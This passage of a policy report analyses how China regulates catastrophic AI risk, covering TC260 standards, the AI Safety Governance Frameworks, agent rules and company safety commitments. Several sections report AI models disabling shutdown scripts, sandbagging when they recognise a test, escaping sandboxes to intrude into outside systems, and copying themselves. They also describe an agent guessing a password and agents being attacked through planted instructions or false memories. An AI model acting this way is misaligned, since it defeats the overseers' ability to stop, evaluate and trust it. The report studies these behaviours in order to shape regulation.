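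China could also build on its system for approving testers. The China Information Technology Security Evaluation Center's *信息安全服务资质申请与维持指南* (2026) explains how companies can apply for and keep a state qualification in AI security services. A similar qualification for dangerous-capability evaluators would have to cover biology, chemistry and the handling of secrets, and few commercial testing firms could meet it at first.

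The most valuable feature for a catastrophic-risk evaluation requirement to borrow is the test's timing, before a public launch. GB/T 45654-2025 also requires companies to have a procedure for repeating their own safety assessment after important model updates. The filing system concentrates on the first launch, and regulators could close part of the gap this leaves by asking to see those repeat assessments.

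The rest would have to be new. Only a specialist can judge whether advice on a failed laboratory procedure would fix it, whereas most people can recognize an obscene answer. Specialists also have to design the tasks. For example, *AI Safety in China #23* describes SafeProtein, a benchmark for AI models that design proteins. Researchers from Peking University and other institutions built it from 429 toxic and viral proteins that laboratory experiments had confirmed.

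Question banks are also a poor way to test AI agents, because they don't measure what an agent does. Researchers at the Shanghai AI Laboratory gave agents control of a simulated service, then overloaded the service or threatened to cut the agents' resources. They checked whether each agent recognised the problem, decided to copy itself, succeeded, and confirmed that the copy had achieved its purpose. A team at Fudan University has automated part of this work. AI Safety in China reports that real code runs the files, databases and tools in the team's test environments, while a language model writes the dialogue. A regulator would need engineers to maintain such environments and to replace them as agents improved or learned to recognise the tests.

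The need for secrecy is a further obstacle. A good set of questions about making a biological weapon is partly a guide to making one, and even a list of the steps where models fail could help an attacker. Because China publishes its mandatory standards, a standard for dangerous-capability evaluations could name the dangers, the approved testers and the consequences of failure, but the tasks would have to stay in a secure laboratory. Companies now write their own questions and submit them to provincial offices, which would be a bad way to handle such material.

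### How a standard becomes binding

Labelling of AI-generated content shows how guidance can become law. In 2023 TC260 published a practice guide on labelling. Conventus Law's *The Basic Requirements for the Security of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* describes the guide as a supporting document for the Interim Measures. In March 2025 the CAC and three other agencies issued a labelling rule alongside a mandatory standard, GB 45438-2025. Both took effect on 1 September 2025. The rule requires labelling, and the standard specifies how to apply both visible labels and hidden ones in a file's metadata.

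Labelling went from a voluntary guide to a binding standard in about two years. The same combination of a rule and a mandatory standard could work for catastrophic risks. The CAC and other agencies would issue a rule specifying which models need an evaluation, and the standard would define what counts as one. The generative AI standard could then cite the new standard in a single clause, as it already does for labelling.

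Labelling, however, was an easy case because it had three advantages that dangerous-capability evaluations lack. Inspectors can see whether a picture carries a label, companies can add one at little cost, and by 2025 deepfakes had given the public plenty of reasons to want labels.

The regulators have since used the same combination for AI companions. SESEC's *SAC/TC260 First Standards Week of 2026* (2026) reports that TC260 planned to develop the mandatory standard in parallel with the CAC's rules. The rules took effect in July 2026, but the committee's AI security group does not expect approval to publish the standard until April 2027. A rule can evidently take effect before its test method is ready, although a release test without an agreed method would leave developers unsure how their models would be tested.

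In August 2026 MIIT also announced a mandatory safety standard for autonomous driving systems, according to China Daily's *Safety standard unveiled for autonomous driving systems* (2026). This is a useful precedent because a failure can kill people. But carmakers already need government approval to sell a new car model, and everybody agrees on what a crash is, while there is no agreement on how much help with a pathogen from an AI model is too much.

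### What TC260 is drafting in 2026

TC260's new AI security group, WG9, first met during a week of standards meetings that began on 31 March 2026. Zhou Bowen, director of the Shanghai AI Laboratory, chairs the group. In April it had 89 member organisations, including the Chinese arms of Microsoft and Siemens. Concordia AI, which publishes the *AI Safety in China* newsletters and works on frontier risks, has also joined. The group therefore includes people who know how to test for catastrophic risks.

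Its published agenda gives little sign that it plans to require such tests. SESEC's *Agenda of SAC/TC260 First Standards Week of 2026* (2026) lists projects on topics including government use of large models, code generation, AI agents, services for minors and the detection of synthetic content. No title mentions catastrophic risks or dangerous capabilities, though the standards may cover more than their titles indicate. The code generation standard, for example, might well deal with malware. By May the group was discussing 16 proposed standards, according to Trivium China's *China holds major AI safety standards meeting* (2026).

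Work outside the group seems to have similar priorities. Chen (2026) reports in *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks* that the authorities have begun building a benchmark for AI models over concerns such as data leaks and hallucinations.

The project that comes closest to addressing loss of control is a mandatory standard for AI agents, proposed by the CAC. SESEC says it would cover agents' permissions and use of tools, human intervention in high-risk operations, activity logs and emergency shutdown. The Standardization Administration of China's *国家标准委关于下达《智能体应用安全基本要求》等29项强制性国家标准计划和相关标准外文版计划的通知* (2026) approved the project on 27 June 2026. Its 18-month timetable, the longest of the 29 projects in the notice, would end around December 2027.

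The government approved the project despite objections from some participants that the definition of an agent is unclear, the technology is immature and binding rules could hold back innovation. The same objections would apply with more force to dangerous-capability evaluations, where the methods are less settled.

An emergency shutdown requirement would be a real safeguard on how agents are built and run, but it wouldn't show whether the underlying model could copy itself to another server or evade a shutdown. A test might come later, since TC260's report on agent safety proposes eight standards, including one on security testing and evaluation. Separately, China Mobile, the lead drafter of the mandatory standard, has proposed an agent security benchmark with 55 metrics in *Security Evaluation Benchmark for AI Agents* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2026), which was submitted to an international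 internet standards body.

TC260 is also producing voluntary documents on AI agents. In July 2026 it issued guidelines for organisations that deploy them, according to Digital Policy Alert's *National Information Security Standardisation Technical Committee issued security guidelines*. MLex's *China seeks views on AI agent interaction security standard* (2026) reported that later that month TC260 published a draft on how agents should interact with one another and with outside tools, which recommends safeguards such as identity checks and access controls.

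The draft on classifying AI application security, published on 15 July 2026, may matter more in the long run. According to China Briefing, it sorts applications by where they are used, what task they perform and how capable and autonomous they are. It then grades them on five levels, from "low" to "extraordinarily major", by combining the probability of a risk with the severity of its effects. China Briefing and Digital Policy Alert's *National Standard on Security Classification and Grading Method* both give the comment deadline as 13 September 2027. The year is probably a mistake, since the usual 60-day comment period would have ended on 13 September 2026.

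Two features of the draft would suit catastrophic risks. It takes capability into account, which the filing system does not. The strictest applicable grade also determines the overall level, so good results on discrimination could not offset a serious danger elsewhere, as they can under the pooled 90% pass mark. China Briefing suggests that the grades could later support heavier filing, assessment or licensing requirements for the riskiest applications. Regulators could then use the grades to choose the few systems that warrant a dangerous-capability evaluation.

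The draft standard will probably be recommended rather than mandatory, and it sorts applications into grades without testing what a model can do. The probability of an attack that has never happened is also hard to estimate, so a developer could argue in good faith for a low grade. The biggest difficulty is that the draft grades applications. When a developer uploads a model's weights, nobody yet knows what applications people will build with it, and an attacker will not submit theirs for grading.

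## Official guidance: the three AI Safety Governance Frameworks, 2024 to 2026

TC260 left catastrophic risks out of its testing standard but covered them in all three versions of its AI Safety Governance Framework, which describes the dangers of AI and recommends ways to reduce them. It published version 1.0 on 9 September 2024, version 2.0 on 15 September 2025 and version 3.0 on 14 September 2026. Developers have no legal duty to follow any version.

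The frameworks are still good evidence of what the CAC's experts worry about. The drafters of the latest version include the Chinese Academy of Cyberspace Studies and the CAC's own Data and Technology Support Centre, according to the official notice, 新华网's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026). Companies also took part, as they had in version 2.0, according to Lin's *AI Guideline for Global Collaboration, Risk Management* (2025). Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* suggests that the CAC also has an institutional reason to keep publishing, because the annual updates help it maintain its influence over AI policy.

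The table shows the main points that each version added on catastrophic risks.

| Version | Misuse | Loss of control | Measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 (2024) | Help for non-experts seeking nuclear, biological or chemical weapons; automated cyberattacks | AI that copies itself and seeks power | Screening of training data; registration of the most capable systems |
| 2.0 (2025) | Weapons knowledge gained by combining a model with document search; "malicious models" built from open-source ones | A sudden leap in intelligence; a principle of preventing loss of control | A safety assessment system; principles for grading risks |
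| 3.0 (2026) | Complex cyberattacks launched with plain-language instructions | Refusal to shut down; deception of evaluators; cyberattacks that an agent starts by itself; self-improvement | A risk management framework for agents |

### Weapons and cyberattacks

TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework (Version 1.0)* (2024) warned that AI could greatly reduce the skill needed to design, make and use nuclear, biological or chemical weapons. It recommended that developers keep sensitive data about such weapons out of training and improve their ability to trace how people use their systems.

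Tracing only works while the developer hosts the model, but screening the training data can help even with open-weight models, because a model can't repeat instructions that it wasn't trained on. It is hard to decide what to screen out, though. A developer can leave out papers on making nerve agents, but leaving out ordinary chemistry would make the model useless to a pesticide company.

Version 2.0 described the problem more realistically. TC260 acknowledged that broad training data includes basic knowledge relevant to these weapons, and that terrorists could combine that knowledge with retrieval, in which a model looks up documents as it answers. A developer therefore can't tell what a model could help with just by checking its training data. Finding out requires a dangerous-capability evaluation, which tests the finished model with its tools connected.

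Other official documents address fewer risks. AI Safety in China reported that China's arms control white paper discussed the combination of AI and dual-use chemicals, which have both civilian and military uses, but did not address AI's role in biological weapons, nuclear weapons or cyberattacks.

The frameworks' treatment of cyberattacks changed most in 2026. Version 1.0 described AI as a tool that helps human attackers find software flaws, crack passwords and write malware. In version 3.0, TC260 gave cyberattacks their own heading, with three entries. The first is that people with little skill can now launch complex attacks by describing what they want in plain language, and can even build and spread autonomous cyber weapons. The second is that defences based on fixed rules and known attack samples may fail. The third is that an agent with a legitimate task may decide by itself to attack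 a system, in severe cases causing large-scale incidents without warning.

Suppose the gardening company from the earlier sections asks an agent to find out why a supplier's price list won't load. The agent finds that the list is behind a login page, guesses the password and copies the list. Nobody asked for anything harmful, so a test that counts refusals of harmful requests would miss the problem. An evaluator would have to give the agent ordinary tasks in a realistic environment and watch what it does.

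The drafters support the third entry with several cases from research and testing in which advanced models completed multi-step simulated attacks, broke out of a test environment and connected to outside networks.

Some of these entries could support faster development rather than testing before release. If the main problem is that defences are falling behind, a government might reasonably want its companies to build stronger models and give them to defenders quickly. TC260 also warns that uneven AI development could upset the balance of cyber capabilities, which is as much a reason to catch up as to be cautious.

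### From a distant scenario to recorded behaviour

All three versions cover loss of control, but the drafters have changed how they describe it. *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026), a Reuters report in The Straits Times, covers the 2024 and 2025 versions. In 2024 TC260 wrote that future AI might obtain outside resources, copy itself, become self-aware and compete with humans for control. In 2025 it added that this could follow a sudden, unexpectedly large leap in intelligence, and adopted "trusted application, preventing loss of control" as a governance principle. An expert commentary on the CAC's website later said the principle was meant to guard against threats to human survival.

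Version 1.0 listed AI's escape from human control under ethical risks. Version 3.0 still mentions it among AI's wider effects on society, but also has an entry under model safety, next to hallucination (made-up output), on models that depart from their expected behaviour. According to this entry, a model might gain system permissions without authorisation, get around safeguards, refuse a user's instructions, deceive evaluators or hide its capabilities.

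The change of category matters because ethical risks usually lead to principles, while engineers are used to testing for technical faults. In 2024 a developer could argue that AI seizing power was too speculative to test for, but that argument would be much harder to make about a model that ignores a shutdown command.

A box in version 3.0 describes incidents reported in the industry. Some models, when ordered to shut down, edited or disabled the shutdown script and continued their task. Others recognised that they were in a test and deliberately performed worse or concealed what they had done. Still others, trying to raise their test scores, broke out of isolation and intruded into real outside systems. The box names no companies, but the last description resembles a July 2026 incident, also covered by The Straits Times, in which escaped OpenAI agents intruded into Hugging Face, a platform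 for sharing models.

The drafters add that such behaviour makes safety evaluations less reliable. For example, a model that can complete 60% of a set of dangerous tasks might recognise nine in ten of them as tests and fail those on purpose. If it performed normally on the remaining tenth, its measured success rate would be 0.1 × 60%, or 6%, and a regulator with a limit of 20% would approve it.

Evaluators can make such a result less likely by disguising the test, or by training the model on similar tasks and checking whether its score jumps. The second method requires access to the model's weights or training system, so a Chinese rule that addressed version 3.0's warning would have to give evaluators deeper access than the filing system does now.

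In the preface, TC260 also writes that AI already shows signs of learning to optimise and improve itself, at a self-reinforcing pace. It asks whether the speed and direction of this improvement will exceed what humans can foresee and control, and concludes that this "needs attention and vigilance". The wording resembles TC260's February 2024 warning about long-term risks.

It is also unclear how urgent officials think these risks are. According to AI Safety in China, a comprehensive safety report by CAICT, MIIT's think tank, acknowledged the risk of losing control of AI but gave it medium-to-low priority because CAICT thought it unlikely in the near term. The report predates the 2026 incidents, so CAICT may have changed its view since. In ChinaTalk's May 2026 interview *Xi-Trump to talk AI Safety, Huh?*, one speaker said of the government's position on AI safety that "they haven't made up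 their mind on what they think of it".

### Open-weight models

In 2024, TC260 gave a fairly mild warning that flaws in foundation models, which are large general models, could pass to the products that companies build on them. In version 2.0, it went further and warned that open-source foundation models make it "easier for criminals to train 'malicious models'". The Carnegie Endowment considered this acknowledgement significant but found the technical response unsatisfying, because TC260 only called for stronger assessment of how flaws spread from foundation and open-source models.

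That response does not match the risk. A flaw that spreads, such as a hidden backdoor, harms companies that use the model in good faith. But someone training a malicious model wants a capable model without working safeguards, and such a model could get a perfect score on an assessment of flaws.

Version 3.0 describes the problem more accurately. TC260 writes that people can remove, weaken or bypass an open-source model's safety mechanisms, and that the developer cannot fix every copy after release. The second point is the strongest reason to test open-weight models before releasing them.

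The same entry criticises closed models, whose weights the developer keeps private. It says that their developers alone design the safeguards, that the rules are opaque, and that outsiders struggle to audit them and users cannot adjust them. These criticisms are fair. A Chinese developer could answer any proposal for stricter rules on open weights by pointing out that TC260 considers closed models unsafe too. The government's wider interest in open-weight models makes that argument more likely to succeed.

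Version 3.0 of the framework also names prohibited acts and draws red lines for downloading and using open-source models, as the state broadcaster CCTV noted in an interview with Wen Yuheng, an AI law scholar (transcript in 华侨网, *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！*, 2026). Companies that care about their reputation may respect those lines, but terrorists will not, and because the framework is voluntary, it carries no penalties for crossing them.

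### What the wording asks of developers

The framework's most direct statement on catastrophic risks is in the principles of version 3.0. The verbs TC260 uses in that statement, and in related aims, show how much it is asking for.

| Verb in the Chinese text | English | What it applies to |
|---|---|---|
| 积极研究 | Actively study | Shared guidelines for responding to catastrophic AI risks |
| 加强 | Strengthen | Prevention of prominent risks such as agents getting out of control |
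| 推动构建 | Promote the building of | Laws, technical monitoring, risk warnings and emergency response |
| 及时采取措施 | Take timely measures | Risks to national security, the public interest or human survival |
| 确保 | Ensure | That AI always remains under human control |
| 鼓励 | Encourage | Development and innovation |

None of these terms requires a developer to run a test. "Ensure" is the strongest, but it sets a goal without specifying who must meet it or how anyone would check. "Take timely measures" may be the most useful to a regulator, who could cite it to justify acting against a dangerous model but would need legal authority from elsewhere.

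"Actively study" is much weaker. The principle does not define a catastrophic risk, name an agency to study it or set a deadline. It also calls for shared guidelines (共识性准则, meaning guidelines based on consensus), and that consensus might be international. The work could therefore lead only to a joint statement with other governments, with no test for Chinese developers.

The section on governance measures uses similar language in its headings, such as "improving", "enhancing" and "strengthening". The section of advice to developers, operators and users is titled "AI Safety guidelines". Under the equivalent advice in version 1.0, developers should test their systems for safety regularly, decide the aims and scope of the tests beforehand, and write a report afterwards. A developer could follow all of this by running a content security test a month after launch.

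When version 3.0 came out, Li Yangchun of the Chinese Academy of Cyberspace Studies told state media that assessment should combine a company's own evaluation, third-party checks, and reviews and spot checks by the regulator (央广网, *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面*, 2026). Testers would also update the content and scenarios of the tests as the technology develops.

This arrangement would suit dangerous-capability evaluations. Companies know their own models best, outside specialists can supply expertise in biology or cyberattacks, and spot checks discourage cheating. It would also improve on the present filing process, in which a company can write and mark its own test. But Li was describing how to organise testing in general, and did not say it should cover dangerous capabilities.

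A second official, Wang Zhiwei, a division head at the CAC's Data and Technology Support Centre, was more specific about what is missing. In the same report, which 央广网 republished from CCTV's news app, Wang said that China urgently needs regular professional testing for poisoned training data and backdoors in open-source components, and of the strength of safety guardrails. The first two concern sabotage by outsiders. Guardrail tests come closer to catastrophic misuse, because testers can try to get past the safeguards and ask for help with a weapon, but they measure how well a model's protections hold, not what it could do without them. Wang, who works for one of the drafting bodies, did not include tests for dangerous capabilities among the most pressing gaps.

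Version 3.0 makes innovation its first priority, but it repeats a formula from the 2024 version, so the wording is not evidence of a turn away from safety in 2026. Both versions pair this priority with a clause that makes preventing AI risks the starting point and ultimate goal. Officials could therefore quote the same sentence to support either blocking or introducing a testing rule.

### Grading risks and managing agents

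A catastrophic-risk test needs a rule for choosing which models to examine, and the grading principles are the closest thing to one in the frameworks. TC260 introduced them in 2025, as SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0* notes, and kept them in version 3.0. They grade risk by where people use a system, how intelligent it is and how widely people use it, with stronger precautions for higher grades.

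Intelligence is a sensible criterion for catastrophic risk, but scale can mislead. A specialist biology model that can plan changes to a virus is more dangerous than a gardening chatbot with modest abilities. Yet if 40 researchers use the biology model and 200,000 people use the chatbot, the biology model ranks lower on scale. It may rank no higher on setting, since a university laboratory sounds harmless. If officials averaged intelligence, scale and setting, the chatbot could end up with the stricter grade.

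The July 2026 draft standard on classifying AI applications largely avoids this problem by applying the strictest grade. But it gives no method for establishing that the biology model belongs in a high grade. That requires testing the model's abilities, so the grading system can't be used to choose which models to test until they have already been tested. A rough first filter, such as a computing-power threshold, would avoid this circularity, and TC260 itself suggested one in 2024.

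Version 3.0's appendix on managing risks from agents is nine pages long in Chinese, three times the length of the appendix on grading. China Daily's *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026) excerpts the CCTV interview, in which Wen said that the attention to agents reflects models' shift from answering questions to performing tasks, since an agent's actions online can now affect the physical world. TC260 had already studied the subject in a 90-page report that mapped 11 threats, according to AI Safety in China.

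In the framework's list of risks, TC260 sorts agent failures into four types, which are easiest to see in an agent that orders supplies for a laboratory:

- Identity and permissions: it uses a manager's credentials to approve its own purchase.
- Reasoning and planning: it misunderstands a request and orders a hazardous chemical in place of a safe one.
- Use of tools: a supplier's website feeds it false instructions.
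- Memory: somebody plants a false record, and the agent relies on it for months.

Most of these are familiar security problems, and companies can reduce them with access controls, logs and human approval for risky steps. These controls lower the chance of an accident even if nobody knows exactly what the underlying model can do. They don't protect against someone who deliberately sets up an agent without them, so they can't replace a dangerous-capability evaluation.

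### Do regulators already use the frameworks?

Wen made the best-known case for taking the frameworks seriously. In the CCTV interview, Wen agreed that version 3.0 isn't mandatory but called it a yardstick that regulators can measure companies against, so companies had better meet it first. Wen also expected companies that follow the guidance to gain more consumer trust.

The first argument is plausible because the CAC has a lot of discretion. It turned one sentence in the Interim Measures into a full review before launch, and some of its staff helped draft the framework. A reviewer who had read about models that hide their abilities might well ask a developer about them. However, Wen said only that regulators can use the framework this way, and gave no example. The published enforcement cases concern missing filings and illegal content. The argument about trust is weaker still, since few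 people choose a chatbot based on whether its developer follows a TC260 appendix.

One reason for scepticism is that Version 3.0 lists 17 inherent risks of AI without ranking them. Models departing from expected behaviour appears alongside poor labelling of training data and inaccurate personal information. A company with a small safety team could work on only the easy risks and truthfully report that it was following the framework. The grading principles only partly answer this criticism, because they prioritise among systems, not among risks.

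TC260 also writes partly for foreign readers. It presents the frameworks as a way to carry out the Global AI Governance Initiative, a diplomatic proposal, and version 3.0 includes a full English translation. An expert quoted by China Daily in November 2025 said that with version 2.0 China was aligning further with international norms. Catastrophic risk is a prominent topic in international meetings on AI, so a Chinese framework that left it out would look incomplete. The frameworks' coverage of catastrophic risk is therefore weaker evidence of domestic plans than it would be in a document written only for Chinese companies.

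### What became of the recommendations

If the frameworks preview later rules, their recommendations should appear in standards and regulations within a few years, whereas if they are mainly lists, most recommendations should never get that far. The table tracks nine recommendations from versions 1.0 and 2.0. They were chosen because they have a clear successor or bear directly on catastrophic risks, so they are not a representative sample.

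| Recommendation | Version | What followed by December 2026 | Binding? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label AI-generated content, visibly and in hidden form | 1.0 | Labelling rule and mandatory standard, September 2025 | Yes |
| Improve ethics review | 1.0 | AI ethics review measures, April 2026 | Yes |
| Protect users from emotional dependence on AI | 2.0 | Companion rules, July 2026 | Yes |
| Keep AI systems under human control | 2.0 | Opinions on agents, May 2026; mandatory agent standard in drafting | Not yet |
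| Prepare for AI emergencies | 1.0 | Emergency response guidelines, September 2025 | No |
| Grade AI systems by risk | 1.0 and 2.0 | Draft standard, July 2026 | No |
| Register systems above a threshold of computing power or reasoning ability | 1.0 | No threshold in the filing system | No |
| Keep weapons data out of training | 1.0 | No specific check in the generative AI standard | No |
| Assess the flaws that open-source models pass on | 2.0 | No required test before weights are released | No |

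The first six rows support the preview reading. Three of the recommendations became binding within two years, which is fast for any regulator, and the one on labelling did so within twelve months. The other three have at least reached a published document or an approved project.

The last three rows relate most closely to catastrophic risks, and none has led to a rule. The registration threshold is the most striking case. In 2024 TC260 recommended registering systems above a certain level of computing power or reasoning ability and requiring safety protections throughout their life cycle. This would have supplied the selection rule that the filing system lacks, but TC260 did not specify the level, and two years later the CAC's forms still do not reflect the recommendation.

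Frontier risks did gain some attention in planning documents. In 2024 Ng said it was unclear how the first framework's frontier risks would enter final standards. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #19* (2025) reported that they had appeared in plans for technical standards by early 2025. The generative AI standard published later that year left them out. *AI Safety in China #26* reported that TC260's list of priorities in April 2026 included risk grading, agent safety and guardrails. At the first meeting of TC260's AI security group, its chair, Zhou Bowen, called for "anticipating frontier risks in advance" and for ways to recognise other countries' evaluation results. Zhou may well press for capability tests, but the group's published projects don't include any.

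The timing of the successful recommendations also suggests that the frameworks do not cause the rules that follow them. The CAC published its draft labelling rule on 14 September 2024, five days after version 1.0, so its officials must have been working on both at once. The government approved the mandatory standard on agents in June 2026, before TC260 published its agent appendix in September. The frameworks seem to combine work already under way in the CAC and TC260 with risks that nobody has started to regulate. A recommendation is therefore a better sign of a coming rule when a draft or an approved project already exists, and dangerous-capability evaluation has neither.

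The companion rules show how detailed Chinese regulation can become once officials take up a concern. According to a legal blog at the University of Cologne, Article 22 requires a security assessment when a provider launches a service, makes major technical changes to it, or reaches a certain number of users. The trigger for technical changes is the most relevant to catastrophic risks, and regulators could copy it almost word for word into a rule on dangerous capabilities.

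On loss of control, guidance is closest to becoming a binding rule in the case of agents. The May 2026 opinions list "operational loss of control" as a security risk, ask developers to improve their ability to detect, block and recover from improper behaviour, and state that users should keep the final decision, according to The Straits Times. The mandatory standard now being drafted would make part of this compulsory, including an emergency shutdown. Version 3.0 reports that some models have disabled their own shutdown scripts, so the drafters have good reason to require more than a stop button. They could require developers to order an agent to stop halfway through a task, repeatedly and under varied conditions, and record whether it does. The test would be modest and affordable for most companies, and it would be China's first mandatory check for a behaviour linked to loss of control.

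## Company conduct: the 2024 safety commitments and what firms have disclosed

On 24 December 2024, 17 Chinese companies signed the Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments, which CAICT drafted and published through the AIIA, the industry alliance it manages. The signatories' conduct since then is the best available evidence of how much Chinese companies test for dangerous capabilities when they face no penalty for skipping the tests.

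### The six promises

AGORA's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments (China AI Industry Alliance)* (2024) lists the first signatories:

- large technology companies: Alibaba, Ant Group, Baidu, Huawei, Tencent and Volcano Engine, which is ByteDance's cloud business
- model start-ups: 01.AI, DeepSeek, MiniMax and Zhipu, which now uses the name Z.ai
- older AI specialists: Fourth Paradigm, iFlytek, Megvii and SenseTime
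- security and telecoms companies: 360, China Mobile and China Telecom's AI subsidiary

Moonshot and StepFun, two start-ups that also build large models, were not on the list of signatories. By January 2026 the list had grown to 22, according to CAICT's *人工智能安全治理研究报告* (2026).

Each company made six promises:

1. Set up a safety team with a named leader, define "realistic safety risk baselines", and take appropriate safety measures when releasing open-source models.
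2. Have red teams, people who attack a model to find its weaknesses, test each model before its release or update.
3. Protect training data from poisoning, and encrypt business and user data.
4. Monitor the hardware and software that AI systems run on, try to break into them regularly, and prepare for incidents.
5. Tell the public about safety measures and about each model's abilities, limits and risks.
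6. Research the risks of new applications, including "uncontrollable elements" in AI agents and robots.

The second promise matters most for catastrophic risk. It covers updates as well as first launches, so in principle it fills a gap in the filing system, which rarely records changes to a model. But for large models, the companies promised to prioritize general abilities such as reasoning, and performance in industry, education, healthcare, finance and law. A company could keep this promise even if its red team checked whether a model gives patients the wrong dose but not whether it could help someone culture a pathogen.

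None of the commitments mentions weapons or mass casualties. The signatories also did not agree on an unacceptable level of risk, on what to do if a model reaches it, or on allowing outside checks. Concordia AI nevertheless called the commitments the strongest collective position on AI safety that Chinese industry had taken. That was probably true in early 2025, though earlier positions had been weak.

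### How they compare with Seoul

Seven months earlier, at a summit in Seoul, the British and South Korean governments had announced similar promises by 16 companies. The table compares the Chinese text with AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024).

| Subject | AIIA commitments, December 2024 | Seoul commitments, May 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Models covered | AI models in general, with extra tests for large ones | Only general-purpose models that match or exceed the most advanced |
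| Testing | Red teaming before release or update | Risk assessment before release and, "as appropriate", before and during training; red teaming for severe and novel threats |
| Limits on risk | "Realistic" baselines that the company sets | Thresholds for intolerable risk, with reasons and examples |
| If a model exceeds the limit | General risk-response procedures, with no duty to stop | No further development or release unless the company can bring the risk down |
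| Outside checks | General "oversight of all stakeholders" | Consider outside evaluations as appropriate; explain how outsiders take part, "if at all" |
| Publication | Safety measures, abilities, limits and risks | The same kinds of information, plus a safety framework by the next summit |
| Open-source releases | Appropriate safety measures | No specific promise |
| Data and infrastructure | Detailed promises on encryption, access, penetration tests and incidents | Cybersecurity and insider-threat safeguards, mainly for unreleased model weights |
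| Research | Risks of agents and robots; uses that help society | Risks to society; uses that help with global challenges |

The biggest difference between the Seoul and AIIA texts is the duty to stop. Suppose a developer finds that its new model can help a novice get past a failed step in growing a virus, and that a little retraining removes every safeguard. Under the Seoul text, the developer would have to hold the model back if it had set a threshold below that level of help. Under the AIIA text, it would have to run the test, disclose the risk and take whatever measures it considered appropriate, but it could then publish the weights.

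The two texts are closer on outside checks than they first appear, because a Seoul signatory can satisfy the wording by explaining that no outsiders were involved.

*DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises* (Singer, 2025) concludes from shared language that the Seoul text directly inspired the AIIA text. Singer suggests that the drafters left out red lines because the government wanted to show that it was embracing AI, after an earlier crackdown on technology companies had done lasting damage. The drafters may also have left them out because the text had to suit a mobile phone operator as well as DeepSeek, and a threshold for help with pathogens means little to a company that mostly buys its models from others.

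China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025) disputes that the shared language reflects a consensus. It argues that the Communist Party's political goals constrain Chinese companies, and that parts of the state's idea of AI safety are unsafe by the standards of freer societies. The objection is persuasive here because 安全 means both safety and security, and in the filing system it includes political content. A company that reports "safety testing" may therefore mean the content security test it was already required to run.

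Zhipu was the only Chinese company among the first 16 signatories at Seoul. Singer reports that the organisers had approached others, and that those companies' absence did not necessarily reflect a lack of interest. MiniMax and 01.AI joined in February 2025, bringing the number of Chinese signatories to three (MLex, 2025). All three also signed the AIIA commitments.

The Seoul signatories made one promise that anyone could check, which was to publish a safety framework by the Paris summit in February 2025. Zhipu had nine months to do this, but MiniMax and 01.AI joined three days before the summit opened and had little chance of meeting the deadline. According to AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* (2025), none of the Chinese signatories had fulfilled the Seoul commitments by the second half of 2025, though compliance elsewhere was also patchy.

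### What happened after the signing

Concordia AI reports that, to follow up, CAICT asked signatories to describe their safety teams and evaluation datasets by 15 March 2025 and encouraged them to share their methods for evaluating risk. CAICT also pointed them to the frontier safety policies of OpenAI and Anthropic as references. In July 2025, 18 companies disclosed what they had done under each of the six promises.

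In its own report, CAICT uses Alibaba's compliance rules on personal information, content, model security and intellectual property to illustrate how a company should set its basic safety goals. Its example of limits on frontier risk is OpenAI, which sorts dangers such as biological weapons into levels and allows release only below a certain level. Its examples of organisations that test against capability thresholds are also foreign. CAICT had strong reason to showcase a Chinese equivalent, so it probably did not know of a good one.

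The same report correctly notes that companies struggle to calculate the probability of events such as the use of AI in biological or chemical weapons. That is a good reason to base thresholds on what a model can do, which a developer can measure, rather than to have no thresholds.

The commitments have changed once, in July 2025, when CAICT and other members of the China AI Safety and Development Association released a revised version, *中国人工智能安全承诺框架* (2025), at the World AI Conference in Shanghai. They added a seventh promise, on international cooperation, and rewrote the sixth so that companies would assess how people might misuse AI in "frontier fields" and prevent misuse in high-risk situations. This is the closest the commitments come to addressing catastrophic misuse. The rewrite also removed the reference to uncontrollable elements in agents, which was the closest they had come to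 addressing loss of control. The promises on baselines and testing are worded almost identically and still include no threshold or duty to stop.

AI Frontiers noted that DeepSeek was absent from this second round. CAICT said it would implement the revised commitments through further disclosure and testing. It has since used the AIIA to recruit companies for its 2026 safety tests, but ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* points out that CAICT had reported most of its earlier results without naming the models. This weakens the alliance's only sanction, damage to a company's reputation, because outsiders can't tell which company a bad result belongs to.

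### Counting published results

In October 2026 the American research firm SemiAnalysis released a count of what Chinese developers publish, covering 857 models that nine companies released between 2021 and 15 September 2026: Alibaba, Baidu, ByteDance, DeepSeek, MiniMax, Moonshot, StepFun, Tencent and Z.ai. Seven of the nine signed the AIIA commitments in 2024, with ByteDance signing through Volcano Engine.

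China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026), citing Reuters, reports that SemiAnalysis found a published safety result it could match to a specific model for 31 releases, or 3.6%. For nine of those, or 1.1% of all releases, the result was available at or before launch. SemiAnalysis found no safety disclosure for 813 releases. By subtraction, the remaining 13 had some disclosure but no model-specific result.

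These numbers cover only what companies published, and companies could have tested privately. Many certainly did, because every public service that passed the generative AI filing needed a content security test. Those results go to the CAC, which does not publish them. The numbers don't show how many companies privately test for dangerous capabilities.

The 3.6% figure counts every release in its denominator, which may also make the companies look worse than they are. If a developer thoroughly tests its flagship model, publishes the result, and then releases seven smaller versions and compressed copies, only one of its eight releases has a result for that exact model. Its disclosure rate is therefore 12.5%, even though the smaller versions are probably less dangerous than the flagship. Counting only the most capable model in each family would be fairer and would almost certainly give a figure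 above 3.6%.

Still, some variants differ substantially from the model they are based on. Z.ai made GLM-5.3, released in August 2026, entirely by training its predecessor further, without changing the design. According to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, its score on a test of attacking hardened software rose from 24.4% to 54.4%. A regulator who exempted updates to already tested models would have missed this increase.

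The count starts in 2021, more than three years before the AIIA commitments, so the totals do not show whether disclosure improved after companies signed. Its "safety-evaluation results" may include rates of refusals or offensive answers, so the share of releases with a published dangerous-capability evaluation is probably lower than 3.6%.

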